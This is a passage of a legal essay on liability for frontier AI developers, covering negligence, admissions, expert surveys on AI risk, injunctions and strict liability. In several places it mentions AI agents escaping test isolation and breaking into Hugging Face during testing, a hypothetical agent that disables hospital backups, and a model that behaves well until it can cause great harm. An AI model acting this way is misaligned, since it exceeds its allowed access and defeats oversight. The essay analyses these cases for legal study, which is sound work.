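What a developer's competitors did can also help show what a reasonable developer would have believed. *The TJ Hooper* (1932), another Second Circuit decision written by Learned Hand, set the limits of this approach. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware in fair weather. A gale blew up, and each tug lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of a radio forecast. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their radios, which the captains personally owned, did not work.

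Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could fairly say it had followed common practice. The court held it liable anyway. Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" and that courts "must in the end say what is required". Industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but a company that follows it can still be held liable.

Hand had already found that radios were cheap, fairly reliable and very useful when he added that if some companies have thought a device necessary, they were right and the others "too slack". Read without that finding, the remark would bind every company to the precautions of the most cautious one. A rival's precaution shows that someone saw the danger and that the precaution was practical, but courts still have to weigh its cost against the harm it prevents. Custom is also weaker evidence for frontier AI than for tugboats,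 since only a handful of companies train the most capable models and they are racing one another.

*Catastrophic Liability* relies partly on the tugboat decision to argue for the legal weight of voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But if a court can find a whole industry's practice inadequate, it can also find a standard inadequate. The framework is also too general to settle most cases. OpenAI's staff could not have used its instruction to identify, measure and manage risks to decide whether to stop the test after the June 27 alert.

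A developer's own safety policy may be more precise. It might require the developer to suspend testing after any unexplained connection to the internet. American courts often let jurors hear about internal rules but do not usually treat them as the legal standard. New York's highest court went further in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), holding that breaking an internal rule is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. If it were, companies would have a reason to write weaker rules. However, customers and regulators can accuse a developer of deception if it advertises its policy and then ignores it.

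Fathom, an organization that works on AI governance, sympathizes with the juror who will have to decide whether an AI company's choice of safety tests was reasonable ten years earlier, when the field was young. Good records can help both sides by showing what the developer knew and when. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research on nuclear power, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, that found thorough documentation can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability.

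### Developers' statements in court

Under American rules of evidence, a plaintiff can use a company's own statements as evidence that what it said was true. Lawyers call these statements admissions, even if the company wasn't confessing to anything, and the company can still contest them. A judge may exclude a statement if the risk that it will unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

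Suppose an executive has said in an interview that AI has a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe. This is a weak admission, because foreseeability concerns the kind of harm that happened. The remark is little evidence that a chatbot would encourage a teenager's suicide or that an agent would steal code. If the same executive had warned that agents keep escaping from test environments, that would be strong evidence in a case like the Hugging Face one.

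A plaintiff can also use a statement to show notice, meaning that the company had heard of the danger. The statement need not be true for this purpose. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes a warning from senior safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the reply of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "we have a lot more to do". The warning came from Jan Leike, who had just left the company, so it might not count as OpenAI's own admission that safety had slipped, but Altman's reply shows that he had heard it.

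Neither remark shows that OpenAI knew what its GPT-4o model might do to a user in a mental health crisis, which is what the Lines case is about. The same complaint quotes OpenAI's concession, after the release, that the model had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". This helps prove that the flaw existed, but it cannot by itself prove what OpenAI knew before the release.

Recklessness, unlike negligence, depends on what the defendant actually believed. It usually means consciously disregarding a known and substantial risk, and it can lead to punitive damages. An executive who sincerely thinks a danger is trivial may be negligent but is probably not reckless. One who has called the same danger grave and then refuses a cheap precaution is much more likely to be found reckless. The risk still has to be substantial in fact, so exaggerated fears about a trivial one should not be enough.

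### What the lawsuits plead

Recent lawsuits have drawn more on AI developers' reassurances than on their warnings. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, the state quotes OpenAI's claims that safety is central to its mission and that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and argues that these claims misled the public. It also alleges that OpenAI knew of ChatGPT's dangers, and seeks to hold its CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable for "utter disregard for the risk to human life". The suit's ten counts include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

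Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is again that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states use whistleblowers' warnings to argue that OpenAI should have known better, and they cite its admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa added a count about the testing of autonomous agents.

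A developer that is frank about risk gives plaintiffs evidence of notice but makes it harder for them to claim deception. A developer is in the worst legal position when it reassures the public while its employees are warning management.

One plaintiff did rely on predictions of catastrophe. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Tamlyn Hunt describes asking a federal court in Hawaii to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures it had itself called for. Hunt cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", though he admits it was probably a joke, and a 2023 statement, signed by Altman, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI replied that regulating AI was a political question for Congress and the president. Hunt's case is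 also weak because the harms he expects in Hawaii include lost jobs and the misuse of local culture, which neither the remark nor the statement mentions.

Courts have so far given only limited guidance. Fathom explains that in *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, the judge let the negligence claim proceed because the developers were allegedly aware of the risks. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling shows only that alleging awareness can keep a claim from being dismissed. How specific the awareness must be is still disputed. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. The suits by Florida and the eight other states are still at an early stage.

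Published risk reports are usually better evidence than interviews because they describe particular tests and results, but they can also help the developer's defense. In its answer in the *Raine* case, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed "thorough testing" and pointed to its published safety scorecard. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini. Ramakrishnan found that developers sued over a model's dangerous behavior have consistently argued that they took reasonable precautions. He found none that argued the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

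Securities filings are less useful to injured people. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business, and their lawyers tend to list everything, so a statement that "our models could cause harm" proves very little. A filing is more useful as evidence when it describes something that has already happened as merely possible. In a 2021 case about Google's parent, Alphabet, the federal appeals court for the western states held that this can mislead investors. Such a filing would mainly expose the company to claims from shareholders, but a victim could compare it with internal records to show what the company knew.

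### The incentive not to investigate

The main objection to basing duties on a developer's own beliefs about risk is that it rewards ignorance. A developer that looks for dangers creates evidence that its model can cause harm and that the developer knew. Margaret Berger made this point about toxic substances in 1997, explaining why a company might rationally decide not to test its products or publish what it found. Ramakrishnan argues that the problem is worse for frontier AI because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. With cars and chemicals, regulators can also demand information from manufacturers. That difference is narrowing, as California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols.

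Liability can give a developer a financial reason not to investigate a risk. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A $1 million investigation would find the flaw and allow a fix that halves the risk, but any jury that saw the findings would hold the developer liable if the harm still happened. The developer would pay $1 million for the investigation and an average of $5 million in damages, or $6 million in total. Suppose also that without an investigation, victims could prove negligence only 30% of the time. Not investigating would then cost the developer $3 million on average, but the expected harm to the public would be $10 million instead of $5 million.

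The incentive disappears if the developer can fix the flaw completely, because there will be no victims to use the findings. It is strongest when a fix would be partial and the developer intends to release the model anyway, which is common with AI. It can also affect how a developer releases a model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company that lets anyone download its model, which leaves no record of who used it. Victims of a cyberattack may then be unable to prove that the model was involved, even though releasing it this way was riskier.

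Constructive knowledge, the legal term for what a defendant should have known, is part of the answer because it prevents a company from escaping liability just by refusing to read the literature. In the example, investigating becomes cheaper once victims of an uninvestigated flaw win more than 60% of the time. Constructive knowledge could raise their chances that far if other researchers had already described the danger, as they had with asbestos. It would help victims much less if only the developer could have found the flaw.

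A duty to test goes further, because failing to test is itself negligent. Plaintiffs are already using this argument. In an *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Irwin, who spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, blames OpenAI's "intentional decision to curtail safety testing". Under *Borel*, the amount of testing should match the danger, so this duty grows with the size of the risk. Deciding how much to test for a danger that only testing would reveal is somewhat circular, but a court can start from what experts already suspect and require more tests if the early results are bad.

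It is harder to prove that a test nobody ran would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for AI, thinks this difficulty will defeat many claims. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof in such cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, the Second Circuit let a judge or jury infer causation when a careless act had raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened. Berger wanted to go further and hold companies liable if they had failed to research their products, without proof that the products could cause the plaintiff's disease. This would give companies a strong reason to test, but some would pay for illnesses they did not cause.

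Mandatory reporting stops a company from hiding what it has found, but doesn't require it to investigate. OpenAI could not have reported the July intrusion during the week it took to discover that its own agents were responsible. Developers therefore also need a duty to investigate, preferably with outsiders doing some of the work. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a developer failed to discover or disclose an incident, or to hire independent investigators. In the example, tripling the damages for uninvestigated flaws would raise the cost of not investigating from $3 million to $9 million, more than the $6 million cost of investigating. He doubts that such measures would be enough and concludes that frontier AI also needs regulation that applies before harm occurs.

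Protected disclosure would instead reduce the legal risk of reporting honestly. Federal law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports out of lawsuits for damages so that investigators can write freely. If plaintiffs could not use a developer's findings, and so won 30% of the time whether or not it had investigated, investigating would cost the developer $2.5 million on average, compared with $3 million for not investigating. But injured people would lose their best evidence, and a reckless developer could use its own report to avoid liability. Protection makes most sense for reports shared promptly with a regulator, provided that victims can still obtain the original logs and messages.

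### An alarmed developer and a dismissive one

Imagine two companies, Alder and Dale, that each sell an AI agent for running hospital computer systems. Each agent has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a shutdown that injures patients and does $50 million of harm. An outside check costing $100,000 would halve the chance, preventing $125,000 of expected harm, so a reasonable developer would buy it. Neither company buys the check, and each agent causes such a shutdown.

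Alder's chief executive has often said that AI has a 20% chance of ending civilization. Alder has also published a report showing that its agent disabled backup systems in 4 of 1,000 simulated hospital shifts. Dale's chief executive calls such worries science fiction, and Dale ran no simulations.

Both companies were negligent if a competent expert would have suspected the danger, whatever their chief executives believed. Alder's patients will find this easier to prove because they can use Alder's own research as evidence. Dale's patients can use it too if Alder published it before Dale released its agent, since Dale should have been keeping up with the field. If Alder had kept its results private, Dale would have a better defense. Dale's patients would then have to persuade a jury that no reasonable company would sell such an agent to hospitals without first testing it in a simulated hospital,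 though that should not be very difficult.

Alder is more likely than Dale to be found reckless, because it knew about the four failures and still refused an inexpensive check. Dale would face the same accusation only if someone had warned it, as people warned Menlove, or if emails showed that it avoided simulations because it feared what they would reveal.

Suppose Alder had bought the check and its agent had failed anyway. Alder could then use its report in its defense, to show that it had looked for the danger and taken the precaution worth taking. Dale would still have nothing to show a jury. Alder's candor therefore hurts its defense mainly when it fails to act on what it finds. Whether or not Alder bought the check, the judge should let jurors see the four failures and be much more reluctant to let them hear about the 20%.

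## Reaching a decision when experts disagree

The law expects a reasonable developer to know what experts know, but experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. They disagree most about the risk of human extinction and much less about the kinds of accident likely to reach a court.

### How far apart the experts are

The most widely quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About half of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given very high figures.

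The wording of the question affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another group about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. Yet 51% of this group gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked the broader question.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for probabilities hides how unsure researchers are. In the summer of 2024, they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about malicious use. But a lawyer who quoted only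 one survey could make researchers look either terrified of extinction or unconcerned about it.

Argument does little to bring experts closer together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) tried to persuade one another. Their median estimates of the probability of extinction still differed about eightfold at the end. The institute then had 11 worried participants and 11 skeptics spend about eight weeks on the question. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Two weeks of cross-examination in court is unlikely to narrow the disagreement more than that.

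The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's May and June 2026 forecasts of catastrophe.

| Source | Event | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | AI researchers | 5% |
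| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% |
| | | AI experts | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| | | Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion, by 2050 | Experts | 62% |
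| | | Superforecasters | 70% |
| | | General public | 35% |

Experts and superforecasters roughly agree on how likely the smaller disaster in the last three rows is, and both groups think it more likely than the public does. They most often expect it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A lawsuit over a hospital shutdown would concern an event much closer to this smaller disaster than to extinction.

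Some of the disagreement about larger disasters may come from different expectations about how fast AI will improve. In the panel's slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans. The median expert's estimate for 2100 is 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about 2% to a catastrophe on this scale and AI experts gave 12%, so different expectations about progress could account for much of that gap. A court judging one existing model can avoid most of this dispute because experts can test what that model does.

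Other panels are gloomier. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The institute's panel gave at most a one in four chance of its smaller disaster by 2031. Some of this gap may arise because the risks overlap and Noetel's list includes gradual harms such as unemployment, but people may also overstate risks when they rate them one at a time. The experts also thought that only five risks would stay above 10% if developers and governments took practical precautions, which is a more useful result for the law.

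The choice of respondents can change the answer even more than the wording. When organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question about extinction, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Opinion may also be changing. In 2023, 35% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed wanted slower AI progress. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

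Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position that a single probability cannot express. They expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They want many kinds of defense and consider society's resilience the most neglected. In the Hand formula, this view bears mostly on which precautions work. A failed AI agent does less harm if a hospital can run on paper for two days, and the hospital may be able to arrange that for less than it would cost the developer to prevent every failure.

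### Proving a disputed risk

In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a disputed fact is more likely true than not. The plaintiff has to prove that the risk was large enough to justify the precaution, but not that a disaster was more than 50% likely. A 1% chance of derailing a train is more than enough to require care.

Suppose a $100,000 precaution would have eliminated the risk of a $100 million loss. The precaution was worth buying if the chance of that loss was above 1 in 1,000. The plaintiff's expert puts the chance at 1 in 100, and the developer's expert puts it at 1 in 100,000. The judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the plaintiff's expert is right and a 60% chance that the developer's expert is. If the judge adopts the more credible expert's figure, the developer wins. But a developer who was equally unsure beforehand would have faced an average chance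 of about 1 in 250, four times the level that justified the precaution.

Averaging is the better method because negligence law asks what a reasonable developer would have done while still unsure. Someone who thinks a gun is probably unloaded still should not point it at a stranger. The plaintiff should therefore have to prove that a reasonable developer would have taken the more alarming estimate seriously, which can be true even if that estimate was probably too high. Defendants are mistaken when they argue that they had no duty because experts disagree and nobody has proved the risk.

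One extreme estimate can dominate an average. A third expert who put the chance at 50% would add one percentage point to the average even if the judge gave that expert only a 2% chance of being right. Courts therefore need a way to exclude unsupported estimates.

Federal courts and many state courts screen expert testimony with the test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two boys with birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and their experts relied on animal studies and a reanalysis of earlier research. The Supreme Court told trial judges to check whether an expert's method is reliable. Judges can consider whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field accepts it. When the appeals court reconsidered the case, it excluded the experts and the families lost.

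Forecasts of extinction would have trouble passing this test. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports the kind of estimate a plaintiff might want a jury to hear. A judge would ask how the researcher reached 10% rather than 1%, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Surveys can show that many researchers took a danger seriously, which is relevant to foreseeability, but they cannot show that the median answer is correct. An engineer who reports that an agent escaped in 3 of 40 tests, and explains how the tests worked, has a much better chance of being allowed to testify.

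A party might also offer AI models' opinions as a neutral alternative. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the 2023 extinction question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree much more closely than human experts do, but they learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from independent.

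Excluding weak evidence hurts whichever side has the burden of proof. A skeptic's estimate of one in a billion is as hard to test as a pessimist's 10%, but if the judge excludes both, the plaintiff loses. Legislatures can move the burden to the developer by requiring approval in advance, as American law does for new drugs, whose makers must show that the drugs are safe and effective. Ignorance about a risk then keeps the product off the market.

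### Suing before any harm

A plaintiff who sues in federal court to stop an activity must first show standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The Supreme Court said in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) that a future injury must be "certainly impending", although it has also accepted a substantial risk of injury.

Some lower courts have let people sue over less probable harms when those harms would be more severe. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), the Second Circuit allowed a man to challenge a rule that let meat from sick cattle into the food supply. Nobody had yet found mad cow disease in the United States, but the court reasoned that the required probability varies with the severity of the harm. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000 was enough for an environmental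 group to sue, because the group could expect two to four of its nearly half a million members to become ill.

The plaintiff must then persuade the judge to grant an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about whales and Navy sonar, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

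State courts have sometimes stopped a danger before anyone was hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a village sued a company that buried toxic waste above an old coal mine. The experts disagreed about whether the ground would sink and whether the chemicals could explode. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to close the site and dig up the waste, because the evidence showed that serious harm was highly probable. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but would have accepted a lower probability when the possible harm was severe enough.

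Ryan's approach is sensible for AI, provided that judges also weigh the harm of stopping the wrong activity. An order against releasing a model therefore needs stronger evidence than an order to isolate a test environment properly. Federal rules generally require a private plaintiff who seeks an order before trial to put up security for the defendant's losses in case the order is mistaken. Few private plaintiffs could cover a frontier developer's losses from even a month's delay.

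### The collider cases

Courts have already faced claims that an experiment might end the world. In 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to halt American participation in the Large Hadron Collider until the government had completed an environmental review. They feared that the collider could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

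The American courts in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* did not decide whether the collider was safe. The trial judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid only $531 million of the more than $5 billion cost and did not control the project, so its role was not a "major federal action" requiring review. The appeals court added that an order against American officials would not have stopped the collider, which was in Europe.

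Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to addressing the substance in 2010, when a citizen argued that the government had a duty to act against the collider. The court refused to hear the complaint because she had offered no coherent account of how the disaster would happen. It reasoned that the size of a feared disaster could not replace such an account, since otherwise anyone could block any research by imagining a terrible enough result.

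In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), law professor Eric Johnson proposed that courts examine how the collider's safety assurances came about. A judge cannot redo the physics, and most people who can were hoping to use the collider. But a judge can ask whether the underlying theory is well established, whether the work may contain mistakes, whether the scientists have neglected contrary evidence, and whether money, careers or loyalty may have influenced them.

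The history of the collider gave some reason for asking, because physicists had twice replaced a safety argument that had sounded conclusive. They first argued that such machines could not make black holes at all. After new theories suggested that the collider might, they argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. When critics pointed out that nobody had observed this evaporation, physicists developed a strong argument from cosmic rays, which have been striking dense stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

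Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put a related point mathematically in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculation of a tiny risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. "Probing the Improbable" uses retractions of published papers as one sign of how often scientific arguments fail. It also cites the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, which was about two and a half times as powerful as expected because the bomb's designers had overlooked a reaction in one of its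 materials.

The argument does not show that the disaster is likely. Its weak point is the last term, because the true chance of disaster might be zero even if a safety report contains a mistake, and it is hard to estimate how often that is not the case. In practice, the argument means that a single safety argument cannot support a risk estimate as low as one in a billion. Several independent arguments give stronger support, because they would all have to be wrong at once.

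AI developers are in a weaker position than the physicists because cosmic rays had been producing collisions like the collider's for billions of years, and nothing comparable has tested advanced AI. OpenAI's July test shows how the formula applies. A model with no route to the internet could hardly have broken into Hugging Face, so the risk looked small as long as the isolation held. Most of the real risk came from the chance that the isolation would fail. Johnson's questions are easier to answer for AI than for physics, since a judge can see whether the people who approved a test worked for the developer, had a launch date to meet or had dismissed an earlier alarm.

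### How regulators act on disputed evidence

Regulators can act before anyone sues, but they also need a rule for deciding when evidence is good enough. The leading American example is the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Benzene causes leukemia at high exposures. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level in air from 10 parts per million to 1, reasoning that no level was known to be safe.

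The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, concluded that the agency first had to find that the existing level posed a "significant risk". He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. The agency did not need scientific certainty and could choose cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

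Justice Marshall objected in dissent that workers would bear the burden of the missing evidence. In 1987 the agency issued the same limit again, this time with an estimate that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers. The requirement produced a better-supported rule, but workers waited seven more years for it.

The decision interpreted one workplace statute, so it does not bind an AI regulator acting under a different one. It would still be a reasonable model for dangers whose frequency developers can measure, such as agents escaping from test environments. It suits unprecedented disasters less well. A regulator could easily find reputable scientists who put the probability of extinction above 1 in 1,000, but could not produce anything like the benzene calculations.

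The precautionary principle allows regulators to act before scientists agree. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. EU law applies the principle to the environment and public health. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists disputed whether the antibiotic was making human infections harder to treat. But the court held that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

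Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid an activity until someone proves it safe, are self-defeating because precautions carry risks too. Blocking a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease, so the principle forbids both approving the drug and blocking it. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice new dangers more than familiar ones. The same objection applies to a ban on testing AI models for hacking skills, which could leave defenders unaware of what the models can do.

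Sunstein's objection has little force against the Rio version of the precautionary principle, which rejects uncertainty only as an excuse for delaying cost-effective measures. Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as officials weigh the precautions' costs and the new dangers they create. For AI, this reasoning supports measures such as isolating systems better and reporting incidents promptly, but it does not settle whether to halt development.

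Regulators may wait for an accident before acting. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that more than 70% of the foreign policy experts the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed considered a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

### What jurors do after an accident

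After an accident, jurors tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured this in 1995. They gave volunteers the same facts about a city that could pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter to prevent a flood. One group decided beforehand whether the city should take the precaution. They were told it was justified if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Another group learned that the flood had happened and decided whether the city had been negligent. Only 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent for omitting it. Warning a third group about hindsight made no significant difference.

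Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne also found this effect in 1999 among adults eligible for jury service, who considered a railroad accident involving a toxic chemical. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found it in 2016 among German judges assessing negligence. But judges can sometimes resist it. Rachlinski and two colleagues reported in 2011 that American judges ruled much the same way on police searches whether or not they knew what the police had found.

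Some revision of a risk estimate after an accident is rational. Someone who thought the risk of an escape was equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000 should, after an escape, consider the higher figure 20 times as likely as the lower one. But the escape is evidence about the true risk, and negligence depends on what was reasonable to believe before it happened.

Before each test, a developer could ask outsiders to estimate the chance of an escape, and could keep a dated record of their answers. Jurors would then see what people had thought without hindsight. The record would help a developer that had reasonably expected no trouble, or the victims if the outsiders had predicted the accident.

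In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after seeing a memo that calculated the cost per car of deaths in fuel fires. A judge later reduced the award. In a 2000 study, Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service written cases about a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives at stake, and mock jurors tended to punish it more for doing so. They also awarded more when the company had put a higher value on each life, even though a company that does so will spend more on safety. Viscusi suggested that jurors used the company's figure as a starting point, so a higher figure led to larger awards.

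The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of real awards. But it does suggest that a company can increase its legal risk by doing the Hand formula calculation. An AI developer might respond by leaving the calculation out of its records, which would make its decisions worse and its victims' cases harder to prove. A better response is to do the calculation and buy every precaution it justifies. Jurors will probably be more forgiving of a developer whose records show that it bought four precautions and rejected a fifth that would have prevented almost nothing.

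### Charging for harm instead of agreeing on risk

Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues that much of this dispute is unnecessary. Regulators need some agreement about the danger to set safety rules in advance, but liability does not require it, because developers pay for the harm that actually occurs and so pay more if AI turns out to be more dangerous.

The best argument for this view is that skeptics give up little by accepting it. Someone who believes that AI will almost never hurt anyone should expect a rule requiring developers to pay for injuries to cost almost nothing. Skeptics and pessimists can therefore accept the same rule even though they expect developers to pay very different amounts. Skeptics' one good reply is that courts make mistakes. A harmless developer may have to defend against weak claims, and jurors may blame AI for losses that had other causes.

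The claim holds much better for strict liability than for negligence. In a negligence case, the court still has to decide how large the risk was before the accident, so it faces the same expert disagreement after the harm, when hindsight can distort its judgment. Under strict liability, the court can skip that question, although legislators or judges must first decide whether strict liability should apply to AI.

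Even strict liability depends on an estimate of the risk, because the developer uses one to decide how much care to take. Suppose a precaution costs $100,000 and would prevent a $50 million accident, so it is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 1 in 500. The true chance is 1 in 100, but the developer believes it is 1 in 5,000, so it expects to save only $10,000 in damages and skips the precaution. If small accidents are frequent, the developer will soon discover its mistake from the damages it pays. Insurers may correct it sooner by charging a higher premium. If the only accident is a catastrophe, the developer will discover its mistake too late to prevent the harm.

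Weil accepts much of this. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he explains that liability works poorly for harms too large for any developer to pay for, unless smaller accidents give warning first. He proposes punitive damages for those smaller accidents, set to reflect the larger disaster that could have happened. But a jury would have to estimate how likely that disaster was, so this part of his system does require a view of the disputed risk.

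Experts also disagree about whether there will be warnings before a catastrophe. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others did not. The recent break-ins by AI agents during testing suggest that this kind of dangerous behavior can appear on a small scale first. But a model that behaved well until it could do great damage would give no such warning, and a court would have no earlier injury to make the developer pay for.

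The victims of some harms cannot realistically sue. Weil's examples are AI misinformation during an election and a developer whose published research leads its rivals to race ahead with less care. The chain from the developer's conduct to anyone's injury is too long for a court to trace. A fraud that took $3 from each of 10 million people would do $30 million of harm, but no single victim would have a reason to hire a lawyer. A class action or a state attorney general might help. If a harm takes 20 years to appear, the company that caused it may no longer exist.

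Human extinction would leave no plaintiffs, courts or developer, so no one could hold the developer liable for it. Suppose a $50 million precaution would slightly reduce the chance of extinction and also lower the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. Whatever the chance of extinction, liability gives the developer a reason to spend only $10 million, the expected saving from making the accident less likely. Only someone acting before a disaster can require the other $40 million, and that person has to decide which experts to believe.

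## Deciding whether developers should pay without proof of fault

A judge can hold a developer strictly liable only after finding that its activity was abnormally dangerous, which depends partly on the size of the risk. In negligence, the care required of a developer rises gradually with the risk. In strict liability, the size of the risk works as a threshold. A careful developer owes nothing unless the risk is above that threshold, in which case it must pay however careful it was.

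### From a flooded mine to six factors

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. Water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not known about the shafts or been careless himself, but in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords made him pay. Justice Blackburn had written in the court below that anyone who keeps something on his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

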